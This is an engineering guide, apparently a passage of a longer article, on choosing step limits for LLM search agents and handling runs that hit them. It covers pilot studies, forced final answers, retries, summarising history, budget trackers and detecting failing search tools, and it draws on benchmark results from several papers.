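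An agent's average number of searches is a poor guide to how high its turn limit should be. IGPO, another training method, rewards each search that makes the correct answer more likely. Its agent trained with a limit of 32 turns made only 2.2 searches on average, but lost 5.4 points when the test limit fell from 8 to 4. A minority of runs must have needed the extra turns. By contrast, agents trained with the GiGPO method averaged about 1.5 searches and did about as well under every limit.

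For all four training methods, testing an agent with a higher limit than in training added at most half a point. Training with a higher limit often lowered scores. Search-R1 scored 49.5 when trained and tested with a limit of 4 turns, and 43.3 with a limit of 32. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unstable training over long runs. The 16-turn agent scored lower than the 32-turn one, so chance in training may also explain part of the difference. The figures here come from the paper's detailed results, which give lower average search counts and a larger maximum gain than its text.

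Higher test limits probably didn't help because of the questions, for which Zhao and colleagues say eight searches are almost always enough. SMTL was trained with up to 120 turns and still improved on BrowseComp when its limit rose to 300 steps. You should know a search model's training limit before you use it, because setting a much lower one without a test is risky. The risk applies even if your questions look easy, since the agent may have learned to make several searches before answering anything.

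### Choosing a limit from a pilot

The most direct way to set a limit is to measure how many steps your own agent needs:

1. Collect questions that resemble real use, including difficult ones, and write reference answers for them.
2. Run the agent with a much higher limit than you expect to need. Keep the model, prompt, search tool and number of parallel calls the same as in the finished system.
3. For each run, record the number of steps, whether the answer was correct, and why the run ended.
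4. If correct runs are still finishing close to the limit, raise the limit and repeat the pilot.
5. Find a high percentile of the steps used by correct runs, such as the 95th or 99th, and add a margin.
6. Run the questions again under the chosen limit and check accuracy, cost and the share of unfinished runs.

The percentile should exclude failed runs. With SMTL, these mostly ended at the limit, so a high percentile over all runs would return the pilot's own limit. But if the pilot's limit is too low, the percentile over correct runs will be too low as well, because it leaves out questions that the agent could have answered with more steps. The fourth step matters for this reason.

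In *OpenTableRAG*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2026) used this procedure for a system that answers questions from a financial database. The system retrieves 15 of 578 tables for each question. For each table, a ReAct agent writes database queries, reads the results or error messages, and tries again if necessary. One iteration is one database query or the final answer, rather than a web search.

In the pilot, the agent received the correct table for each of 140 questions and could take up to 15 iterations. For Qwen3.8-27B's correct answers, the 99th percentile was 8 iterations. Lin, Chou and colleagues multiplied this by 1.5 to set the limit at 12. GPT-6.1 Terra, the stronger model, came close to its best accuracy within about three iterations. A shared limit of 12 shouldn't add many unnecessary iterations for that model if it usually stops by itself.

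But the pilot doesn't show how long runs last on the wrong table. In use, the agent works on all 15 tables separately, and most of them can't answer the question. The limit of 12 therefore allows up to 180 iterations for one question. A pilot for a search agent should likewise include questions that the documents can't answer, because those runs are likely to be the longest.

The 99th percentile is hard to estimate from a small pilot. With 100 correct runs, there is a 37% chance that the longest is shorter than the true 99th percentile. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 independent correct runs, or about 60 for the 95th percentile. Repeated runs of the same question are less informative than new questions. A small pilot should therefore use the 95th percentile and a larger margin. The factor of 1.5 is only a rule of thumb.

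You can also use the pilot to fill in the accuracy formula. For each candidate limit, you can count the runs that had answered by that step and calculate the share of those that were correct. To estimate $b$, you can cut off the history of each run that hadn't answered by then at that limit and ask the model to answer from what remains. Lin, Chou and colleagues similarly counted the correct answers that had arrived within each number of iterations, but they didn't use forced answers.

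### When the agent knows its budget

Estimating results at several limits from one set of runs assumes that the agent would take the same first steps under any limit. This is reasonable if the agent doesn't know the limit. If the prompt includes the number of calls remaining, the agent may plan differently when it has 10 calls left than when it has 100.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. Their Budget Tracker starts each run with brief advice on how to use tools at different budget levels. After each tool result, it adds the number of calls used and remaining. The test below used Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, and the limit applied separately to searches and page visits.

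| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct (%) | Searches per question | Pages opened per question | Cost per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| ReAct | 30 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| ReAct | 100 | 12.6 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| ReAct with Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

Without the tracker, the agent made about 14 searches per question whether the limit was 30 or 100. It often stopped because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck. With the tracker and a limit of 10, it was as accurate as the plain agent with a limit of 100, made 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less. It also opened nearly twice as many pages as the plain agent did with a limit of 10.

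A pilot of the plain agent would have suggested a limit well above 10, because its runs averaged 14 searches, but the agent with the tracker reached the same accuracy with a limit of 10. Piloting with the tracker can also mislead. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the tracker let the agent keep improving at larger budgets where plain ReAct had levelled off. So an agent that sees 100 calls remaining may use more of them than it needs, which would raise the percentile you read from the pilot.

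These differences are uncertain because accuracy is low and varies between runs. At a limit of 100, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 12.6% to 14.6%, and each score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gained between one and two points. But all three models improved with the tracker on all three search benchmarks in that test.

If the finished system won't show the agent its step budget, the pilot shouldn't either, and one set of long runs can then give a first estimate for every lower limit. If the finished system will show the budget, the long pilot should serve only to choose a few candidate limits, and the questions need to be run again under each one with the budget shown.

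## Getting an answer when the limit is reached

Some agent frameworks return only an error when a run hits its limit, even though such a run has usually cost more than one that finished. A better default is to reserve one last model call in which the model must answer, but may say that it found nothing. The harness can also fall back to a single search, start a fresh attempt, or let the agent continue from a summary. The right choice depends on what stopped the run and how harmful a wrong answer would be.

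### How runs end without an answer

| What stops the run | What it looks like | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | The agent is still searching at its last step | Forced answer |
| Time limit | One slow website uses up the time the user will wait | Forced answer, with time reserved for it |
| Full context window | Long pages fill the history before the step limit | Delete or summarize old results, then continue |
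| Malformed tool call | The harness can't read the model's search request | Show the model the error and let it try again |
| Output limit | The model spends its whole output allowance on reasoning | Repeat the call with a larger allowance |

Most of Tongyi-DeepResearch's unfinished runs in Liu and Zhu's experiment had filled the context window, so a higher step limit would not have helped them.

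A model can fail to answer even when it has all the evidence. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, gave models the exact documents they needed and examined 50 questions on which DeepSeek-R1 scored zero. It didn't answer 15 of them, either using all its output tokens for reasoning or replying that the documents weren't enough.

### What agent frameworks return at the limit

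| Framework | Default limit | Result at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns | An error, or a message that the developer has written |
| LangGraph | A built-in limit, which the developer can raise | An error |
| DSPy's ReAct module (older documentation) | 5 steps | An empty string |

A run in OpenAI's framework that exceeds its turn limit raises a MaxTurnsExceeded error, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. Developers can add a handler that returns a fixed message instead, such as a request to narrow the question. The handler covers only the turn limit, so malformed tool calls and slow tools still raise their own errors. The default limit is 10 turns, according to Tessl, a third-party site that summarizes software packages.

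According to LangChain's LangGraph help page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, an infinite loop in the developer's code usually causes the error, but complex programs can also reach the default limit in normal use. It is therefore safer to set the limit yourself.

Frameworks also measure their limits in different units. In OpenAI's framework, a turn is one model call plus any searches it requests, so 10 turns allow nine rounds of searching and an answer. LangGraph usually counts the model call and the search as separate steps, so the same run takes 19 steps.

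Raising an error at the limit can also discard the work already done. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reported that neither a final answer nor the last tool result was available after the error. Allowing one more round of tool calls raised the same error. The model probably used the extra round to call another tool, so forcing an answer means preventing further searches.

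### Reserving the last step

The loop below keeps one step, some time and some space in the context window for a forced answer:

```
function run(question):
    history = [instructions, question]
    repeat STEP_LIMIT - 1 times:
        if time_left() < TIME_RESERVE: stop repeating
        if tokens_left(history) < TOKEN_RESERVE: stop repeating
        reply = model(history, searching = allowed)
        if reply is an answer:
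            return reply, status = "finished"
        add reply to history
        if reply is a malformed call:
            add the error message to history
        else:
            add search_results(reply) to history
    add to history: "You can't search any more. Answer from the
        results above. If they don't contain the answer, say so
        and list what is missing."
    return model(history, searching = forbidden), status = "forced"
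```

The harness checks the space before each search, so the token reserve has to hold one more model reply, the longest possible search result and the final answer. The time reserve has to cover the slowest search you allow and the final call. Malformed calls use up steps, so a model that keeps making them still reaches the forced answer. The status lets the application label forced answers and you count them.

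If the prompt is 1,000 tokens and each search adds 2,000, a model forced to answer after ten searches reads 21,000 tokens to produce that answer. Without caching, this is about a sixth of the run's total input.

JAM, described in *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), answers questions from long records such as past conversations. One model searches the records for up to 20 rounds, then uses a reserved step to collect the relevant evidence and its sources for a second model, which answers. This step doesn't count as a round, and it is the same whether the first model decided it had enough evidence or ran out of rounds.

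Few of JAM's runs needed a forced answer. The median run took three rounds on three of the four benchmarks and six on the fourth, a version of HotpotQA, where 4.7% of runs used all 20 rounds. On each of the other benchmarks, at most 0.4% did. Forced answers can therefore add only a few points to JAM's scores, and Yan and colleagues don't report how many were correct.

An agent that explores several paths has to choose which one to answer from. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, describe a search that keeps a tree of partial runs. After each search, the model estimates how much the result added, and the harness updates that path's score $V$. The chance of extending path $i$ next is

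$$P(i)=\frac{V_i^{1/r}}{\sum_j V_j^{1/r}}$$

where $r$ is the share of the budget that remains, taking whichever of tool calls and output tokens is closer to running out. If two paths score 8 and 4, the harness extends the better one 67% of the time at the start and 94% of the time when a quarter of the budget is left. If the tool calls run out, or the tokens nearly do, before any path has an answer, the model has to answer from the unfinished path with the highest score.

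With gpt-oss-20b and five tool calls, this method averaged 33.8% exact match on four multi-hop question sets. The baseline, which made as many separate runs as the budget allowed and took the most common answer, scored 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with twenty. The baseline counts only completed runs, so part of its low score with five calls may come from questions on which no run finished. Li, Deng and colleagues didn't test the forced answer separately, and better choices about where to search probably explain much of the gain.

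Raising the limit is often a poor substitute for a forced answer. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on BrowseComp and found that 42.8% of runs used up a limit of 30 searches, while 2.6% used up a limit of 100. Accuracy rose only from 9.0% to 10.0%. By the earlier accuracy formula, the runs that the higher limit allowed to finish were correct only about 2.5 percentage points more often than if they had stopped at 30.

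### Falling back to one search or to the model's memory

A fallback discards the agent's history and answers by a simpler method. It suits runs that went off topic or filled up with irrelevant text, because a forced answer would have to rely on that text.

HERB, a benchmark by Choubey and colleagues, shows how much the value of a single search depends on the question. It has 815 answerable questions about a simulated software company with 39,190 messages, documents, meeting transcripts and other records. GPT-4o answered them either after one search combining BM25 and embeddings or as a ReAct agent with extra tools for looking up staff, customers and code changes. The agent could make up to 20 tool calls. If a second model judged the agent's response unsatisfactory, the harness fell back to the single search.

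On questions about content, such as product feedback, the single search scored 34.9 out of 100 and the agent 32.2. On questions that asked for a customer's name, the single search scored 0 and the agent 41.4. Falling back to one search is therefore reasonable for content questions but useless for customer-name questions, which need the lookup tools.

The model's own memory is a reasonable fallback only for public facts. Yao and colleagues' switch to sampled reasoning helped on HotpotQA, whose answers are in Wikipedia. On HERB, GPT-4o without documents scored 0 on three of the four question types, since its questions are about a company that exists only in the benchmark.

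Forced answers can also rely on the model's memory more than they appear to. Liu and colleagues tested BATS, an agent that plans and checks its work within a budget, on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of Chinese web questions. With a limit of three searches and three page visits, and a forced answer if either ran out, it got 29.8% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it used, got 27.8% right with no tools. You can check for this by running the model once on your own questions without search.

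### Starting over

A new attempt helps if the first one failed by chance, for example because an early query led the agent in the wrong direction. It helps less if the documents don't contain the answer.

Choubey and colleagues tested retries on HERB by allowing GPT-4o up to 1, 5, 10 or 20 complete runs per question. The harness stopped as soon as a judge model accepted that a run had produced an answer, and used the single search if none had. The benchmark also includes 699 questions that the records can't answer, which test whether a system recognizes missing information.

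| Attempts allowed | Content | People | Customers | Files and links | Average | Unanswerable questions recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 41.4 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 34.1 | 28.3 | 45.3 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 28.2 | 45.6 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 46.4 | 40.7 | 37.3 | 19.2 |

The average score rose from 32.96 to 37.29, mostly within the first five attempts. The fall in the last column almost certainly means that the agent got worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. Choubey and colleagues describe the column in their text as the share of unanswered questions, which would make the fall an improvement, but their main results give the same figure, 23.03%, as the share of unanswerable questions that the agent correctly recognized. The second reading also fits their warning that more attempts bring more invented answers.

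Going from 5 attempts to 20 gained 0.55 points on answerable questions and lost 1.43 on unanswerable ones. If points on both kinds of question count equally and cost is ignored, the extra attempts are worthwhile only when fewer than about 28% of questions are unanswerable.

Attempts at the same question also tend to end the same way. One agent recognized 23% of unanswerable questions on one attempt and still recognized 20.6% after five. If the attempts were independent, it would have recognized almost none, because a single invented answer ends the process.

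The experiment mostly measures retries after short runs rather than after runs that hit the limit. In a sample of 50 of the agent's runs, 45 used only one or two tools. Newer models may also gain less from retries than GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

The rule for choosing among attempts also matters. HERB's harness keeps the first answer that the judge accepts. Liu and colleagues let BATS make new attempts until its budget ran out, then had a model pick the best answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp this way, compared with 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check.

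### Summarizing and continuing

If the context window fills up while the agent is still making progress, the harness can replace the history with a summary and let the agent continue. The summary keeps facts that a fresh attempt would have to find again.

*G-ReAct* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the search in rounds. Before the first search, the model turns the question into a graph of the unknowns in it and the conditions that connect them. A round ends when the agent has an answer, the context is nearly full, time runs out or the agent reaches its call limit. If there is no answer, a model call without tools updates a record of the facts found so far, the candidates for each unknown and the conditions still to check. The next round starts from the question, the graph and this record, without the old search results. After the last round, the agent has to give the candidate answer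 that meets the most conditions.

The best point at which to summarize was well before the largest window they tested filled up. On XBench-DeepSearch, a benchmark of hard web questions, the results were:

| Context size that triggers the summary (tokens) | Runs with an answer (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 93.7 | 70.0 |
| 64,000 | 98.3 | 75.0 |
| 96,000 | 96.3 | 70.7 |
| 128,000 | 94.0 | 67.7 |

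Moving the trigger from 128,000 tokens to 64,000 raised the share of runs with an answer by 4.3 points and accuracy by 7.3 points. At least three points of the accuracy gain must therefore come from better answers rather than from more runs finishing. The benchmark has only 100 questions, so chance may explain some of the differences. Removing the record that carries over between rounds lowered accuracy by about five points, both on this benchmark and on BrowseComp-ZH.

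Summarizing the history helps little when runs rarely fill the context window. Liu and colleagues tested SLIM, a search agent that by default allows 100 steps and summarizes its history every 50. On BrowseComp, it scored within about a point of plain ReAct with each of three models, higher with two and lower with one. Plain ReAct made about 14 searches per question with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so if SLIM's runs were similar, most ended before the first summary.

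### Showing the agent how much budget is left

An agent that can see its limit approaching may answer before it is forced to. In the main test of Budget Tracker, Liu and colleagues allowed up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the tracker, averaged over three runs.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
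|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

HLE-Search contains 200 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam that need a search. The gains range from 1.0 to 2.6 points, and many are no larger than the variation between runs.

The tracker lowers cost only if you also lower the limit. In the earlier comparison on BrowseComp, the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 was cheaper than the plain agent with a limit of 100, but cost about 30% more than the plain agent with the same limit. These costs include tokens and a flat 0.1 cents per search or page visit.

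The gains were much larger on tasks where the limit cut off many runs. Liu and colleagues also gave the tracker to Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs to fix. With a limit of 50 calls, the plain agent used an average of 46 and fixed 36.8% of the bugs. With the tracker, it made about as many calls and fixed 55.4%, and the cost rose from 18.5 to 18.9 cents per bug. At a limit of 70, the gain was seven percentage points.

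The coding agent probably gained from submitting a fix before the cutoff, while on BrowseComp almost no runs reached the limit of 100. So the tracker is most useful when the limit is tight or many runs end unfinished. Forcing an answer at the limit is still necessary, partly because an agent that knows its budget may put off answering until the budget has almost run out.

### A wrong answer or no answer

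On most benchmarks, a wrong answer and a missing answer both score zero, so forcing an agent to answer at the step limit can't lower its score. But a wrong answer may harm users more than no answer.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs $c$, and no answer costs $d$, perhaps because someone has to look it up by hand. If the forced answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it is better than giving none when

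$$p-(1-p)\,c>-d,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c-d}{1+c}$$

For suggestions that the user will check anyway, $c$ might be 0.25. If there is no penalty for giving no answer, a forced answer is then worthwhile when it has more than a 20% chance of being correct. For a notice period in a lease, where a mistake could be expensive, $c$ might be 4, which raises the threshold to 80%. If the user would otherwise have to look up the notice period by hand, and that carries a penalty of 0.5, the threshold falls to 70%.

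You can estimate $p$ as the share of forced answers in your pilot that were correct, if possible separately for each type of question. In the earlier example, where 30% of forced answers were correct, showing them is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.43, again assuming no penalty for giving no answer. Asking the model how confident it is would be simpler, but models tend to be overconfident about their own work. Because of this, Li, Deng and colleagues had their model score the progress made at each step rather than the overall state of the run.

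A model that is allowed to reply "not found" may not do so. On HERB's unanswerable questions, GPT-4o recognized the missing information 88.7% of the time with no documents, but only 25.3% of the time after a single search. With no documents, the model has little choice but to decline, while related passages can make an invented answer look supported. The risk is particularly high when the model must answer at the step limit, because it has often run many searches that returned related but insufficient text.

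Models differ greatly in how often they recognize unanswerable questions. As the ReAct agent on HERB, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 63.7% of them and o4-mini only 6.0%. If wrong answers would cause serious problems, testing a model on questions that your documents can't answer is as important as testing its accuracy.

A forced answer can also be partial. If the agent has found the founder and her birthplace but not the town's population, it can give the first two with their sources and say that it didn't find the population, so the user has only that left to look up.

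## Agents that keep searching when the search is failing

A search tool can fail without reporting an error. If the index is out of date or never held the right documents, the tool still returns its best matches, and they are useless. The agent often notes that the results are irrelevant, then keeps searching until it runs out of steps. A filter that blocks repeated queries won't catch this if the agent words each query differently.

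Prompt instructions do not reliably stop agents from continuing a failing search. A harness rule that makes the agent answer after several useless results in a row works better. But if the rule acts too early, it also cuts off searches that were about to succeed.

### A search tool that fails on purpose

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested seven models with a search tool whose failures they controlled. Each HotpotQA question had its own knowledge base of ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two of which contained the supporting facts. The agent could take up to eight actions per question, each of which was to search, look up a word in the current paragraph, or finish with an answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's knowledge base.

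The tool came in six versions. One never failed, one always failed, and one failed from the third result on. The other three failed for the first one, two and three results respectively, then recovered. The average success rates below weight the six versions equally.

The experimenters asked the model whether each result was useful or useless, using a temporary copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't influence the run. Wherever they recorded these judgments, the models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. When a supporting paragraph first appeared, they called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, except for Qwen2.5-7B, which did so 57% of the time.

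The models rarely acted on these judgments. The table covers the version that always failed, with 300 questions per model. Search-R1 is a 7B model trained to search.

| Agent | Questions with five useless results in a row | Answered unaided after that |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

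The seventh model, Claude Sonnet 5, ran on only 100 questions. It got five useless results in a row on 65 of them, and its unaided runs used all eight actions on 29 of those 65.

Continuing to search was usually a mistake. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions, or 40%. The three smallest models would have been right on 15% to 17% if they had answered at that point, compared with at most 7% when they continued. These answers came from memory, since the search had returned nothing useful, and HotpotQA asks about Wikipedia, which language models know well. For private documents, the right response at this point is usually "not found".

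The models might have continued because they expected more searching to help, so Zhang, Wan and colleagues also asked them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B was too optimistic about continuing, while Qwen2.5-7B was too optimistic about answering. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favored answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

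Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, offer another explanation, that models judge search results less objectively when they wrote the query themselves. They gave models irrelevant Google results and let them choose between opening a page and searching again. Most models did about 15% to 30% better when the results were presented as outside information than when the history presented the query as the model's own.

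The two findings are compatible if writing the query affects a model's next action more than its answer to a direct question. The copied conversations also contained the model's own queries, and the judgments were still accurate. However, paragraphs from unrelated questions are easy to dismiss. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues used on-topic paragraphs that lacked the needed facts, the models called 76% to 97% of them useless. With these paragraphs, unaided agents answered after five useless results on 2% to 23% of questions, so they usually kept searching.

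### Telling a deadline from a decision

Success rates don't show why an agent stopped. Suppose one agent answers after five useless results and another answers only on its last allowed action. If the search fails throughout, both answer from memory and score about the same. If they were allowed twice as many actions, the first would stop at the same point and the second would make about twice as many searches.

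An agent that answers more often after four or five failures than after one or two is not necessarily responding to the failures. When the tool fails from the start, more failures also mean that more time has passed. A simulated agent that always answered on its sixth action scored +0.5 on a test of this difference, although it ignored the evidence.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step. In group A, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In group B, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. If $p_{A,t}$ and $p_{B,t}$ are the shares of runs in each group that answer after $t$ results, and $n_{A,t}$ and $n_{B,t}$ are the numbers of runs, the measure is

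$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_{t=3}^{6}w_t\,(p_{A,t}-p_{B,t})}{\sum_{t=3}^{6}w_t},\qquad w_t=\frac{n_{A,t}\,n_{B,t}}{n_{A,t}+n_{B,t}}$$

For example, suppose each group has 100 runs after five results. An agent that answers after five useless results in a row answers in all of group A and none of group B, a difference of 1. An agent that always answers on its sixth action answers in all 200 runs, and one that waits for its eighth action answers in none of them, so the difference is 0 for both. An agent that mostly answers once it has found something useful might answer in 5 runs of group A and 25 of group B, a difference of −0.20.

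A rule of five scores about +0.38 in simulations rather than 1, because $\Delta$ also covers steps at which the rule can't apply yet. The four unaided open-weight models scored between −0.02 and −0.11, so a longer run of useless results did not make them more likely to answer.

### What changes when you tell the agent more

Zhang, Wan and colleagues then tried five additions to the prompt:

- Permission: the agent may answer from its own knowledge.
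- Budget: permission, plus the limit of eight actions, a countdown, and a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong.
- Stated rule: permission, plus an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row.
- Price: the budget, plus a cost of 0.05 points per search or lookup, against 1 point for a correct answer.
- Visible count: after each result, the agent sees its own judgment and the number of useless results in a row, and decides whether to continue.

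Under the enforced rule, the harness removes the search tools after five "useless" judgments in a row. The table shows average success in percent, with $\Delta$ in parentheses.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 26.3 (−0.02) | 44.8 (−0.06) | 50.9 (−0.07) |
| Permission | 26.9 (−0.19) | 42.3 (−0.32) | 51.7 (+0.01) |
| Budget | 31.2 (−0.10) | 46.4 (−0.20) | 58.1 (0.00) |
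| Stated rule | 26.7 (+0.09) | 43.9 (−0.18) | 52.6 (+0.08) |
| Price | 31.7 (−0.17) | 45.8 (−0.19) | 57.5 (+0.09) |
| Visible count | 26.6 (−0.14) | 42.6 (−0.15) | not tested |
| Enforced rule | 32.8 (+0.37) | 47.4 (+0.33) | 57.2 (+0.33) |
| Budget and enforced rule | 33.7 (+0.27) | 47.8 (+0.20) | 57.8 (+0.19) |

Permission to stop searching made Qwen3-8B answer too soon. When the search recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of the questions before it saw a real result. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the stated rule slightly, and the two other open-weight models didn't follow it at all. Showing the count to Qwen2.5-7B raised its average success from 19.2% to 36.0%, but only because the model stopped early regardless of the evidence. None of the three models that saw the count became more likely to stop as it rose, so losing count is probably not the problem.

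A stated budget improved success about as much as the enforced rule. For Qwen2.5-7B, which often gave up after one bad result, it did much better, at 32.8% against 23.7%. But the smaller models mostly waited for the deadline. With the failing tool, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last possible action. Doubling the limit to 16 actions shows what this costs. These are the average numbers of searches and lookups per question when the tool always failed:

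| Model | Budget stated, 8 actions | Budget stated, 16 actions | Enforced rule, 8 actions | Enforced rule, 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 13.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 14.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The extra searches under the stated budget raised or lowered success by at most two points. A generous limit can therefore make every failing search longer if the agent is shown its budget. Stating the budget still helps the agent answer before the cutoff, and larger models may not wait so long to answer. Qwen3-32B answered only one action later when its limit doubled. In web searches, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed more than 50 calls on only 0.8% of BrowseComp questions.

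Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with the price stated, scoring 66.3% on 200 questions, compared with 61.1% with the rule enforced, 56.1% with the rule stated and 51.8% unaided. With the price stated, it answered almost every question on the failing tool, typically on its seventh action, but the evidence didn't affect when it stopped. The runs with the rule or the price stated also had formatting-error fixes that the older runs lacked, which may explain part of the price's lead.

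Letting the model reason at length before each action didn't solve the problem. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when the search tool was failing, up from 11%. But when the search recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

### Letting the harness stop the search

The enforced rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 0.501 to 0.598. Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 0.632 to 0.653, but with 100 questions that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.051). On the tool that always failed, Haiku's success rose from 0% to 38% and Sonnet's from 40% to 51%. Sonnet had less to gain because it was the only unaided model whose stopping already depended to some extent on the evidence.

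Real search tools probably fail less often than this one. If yours failed completely on 5% of questions and worked normally on the rest, a 38-point gain on the failed questions would add only about two points overall.

Part of the gain comes from forcing an answer at some point. As a control, Zhang, Wan and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts on its search results with random ones that were "useless" equally often. The random verdicts produced most of the rule's 4.5-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B but almost none of its 2.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B, so for Qwen3-8B the gain depended on when the answer was forced.

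A detector that needs no model did about as well as the judgments. It marks a result as useless if its first 400 characters contain fewer than a quarter of the question's content words. It needs testing before you use it on multi-hop questions, since a useful page, such as one with the population of the founder's town, may share almost no words with the question.

### Searches that would have recovered

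One useless result is weak evidence that a search has failed, because the next query may work. In the main experiment the tool recovered after at most three failures, so a rule of five rarely gave up too soon. Zhang, Wan and colleagues then let the tool recover later and measured success in percent:

| Model | Never recovers | Recovers after 4 failures | Recovers after 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
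| Qwen3-8B, unaided | 0.7 | 47.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, enforced rule | 15.3 | 45.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, unaided | 2.7 | 51.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, enforced rule | 26.7 | 53.3 | 29.0 |

After five failures, the agent can't tell a tool that is about to recover from one that never will. Suppose a share $q$ of such tools recovers on the next search. If the rule gains $g$ points when the tool stays broken and loses $l$ points when it recovers, it raises success as long as

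$$q<\frac{g}{g+l}$$

For Qwen3-8B, $g$ is 14.6 and $l$ is 21.3, so the rule helps if fewer than about 41% of the tools recover. For Qwen3-32B the threshold is about 64%. These thresholds leave out the time and tokens that searching uses, and counting them would favor the rule. They also assume that the model can often answer from memory. With private documents $g$ is close to zero, so the rule mainly saves time and tokens, and even a modest chance of recovery can justify a few more searches.

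Zhang, Wan and colleagues chose a limit of five useless results in a row because it gave the best average success for the three smallest models on 100 separate questions. Those questions used the same small knowledge bases, and a working search over ten paragraphs seldom returns five useless results in a row. A search over 100,000 web pages often does. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus, the great majority of searches added no new evidence, yet the agents got 38% to 74% of the questions right. Stopping after five useless results might have cut off some of the successful runs. Zhang, Wan and colleagues' experiment also leaves out the most common reason for useless results, a poor query, because no rewording could help while the tool was failing.

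### A tool that reports its own failure

The search tool can report when it has found nothing, so you don't have to count useless results. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested this with 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They removed the pages each question needed, so no search could find the answer, and allowed up to eight searches.

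A failing search can end in a quick wrong answer as well as in a long loop. With an ordinary search tool, Qwen3-8B made only 1.2 to 1.4 searches on average and answered about four in five questions wrong, although it had searched to the limit in the other experiment. The two experiments differed in both their prompts and their search results. With the ordinary tool, the passages matched the question's words, and 65% of the agents' answers copied text from an irrelevant passage.

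The table gives the share of unanswerable HotpotQA questions on which each agent replied "unknown" or something similar.

| Agent | Ordinary tool (%) | Prompt says to answer "unknown" without evidence (%) | Tool reports that it found nothing reliable (%) | Report also suggests a new query or "unknown" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3 | 17.7 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.3 | 51.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
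| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 47.3 | 80.3 | 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3 | 16.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Search-R1 | 0.0 | not tested | 0.7 | 4.0 |

The two Claude 5.5 models mostly answered from memory, and with the reporting tool they were right about 39% of the time across both question sets. Answering from memory is reasonable for Wikipedia questions but risky for a company's records. Search-R1 searched more after each report, and in 72% of its wrong runs it described a finding it had not retrieved.

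The wording of the tool's report also affects how long a run lasts. When the tool reported only a failure, Qwen3-8B's average on HotpotQA rose from 1.4 to 4.1 searches. When the report suggested what to do next, the average was 1.7.

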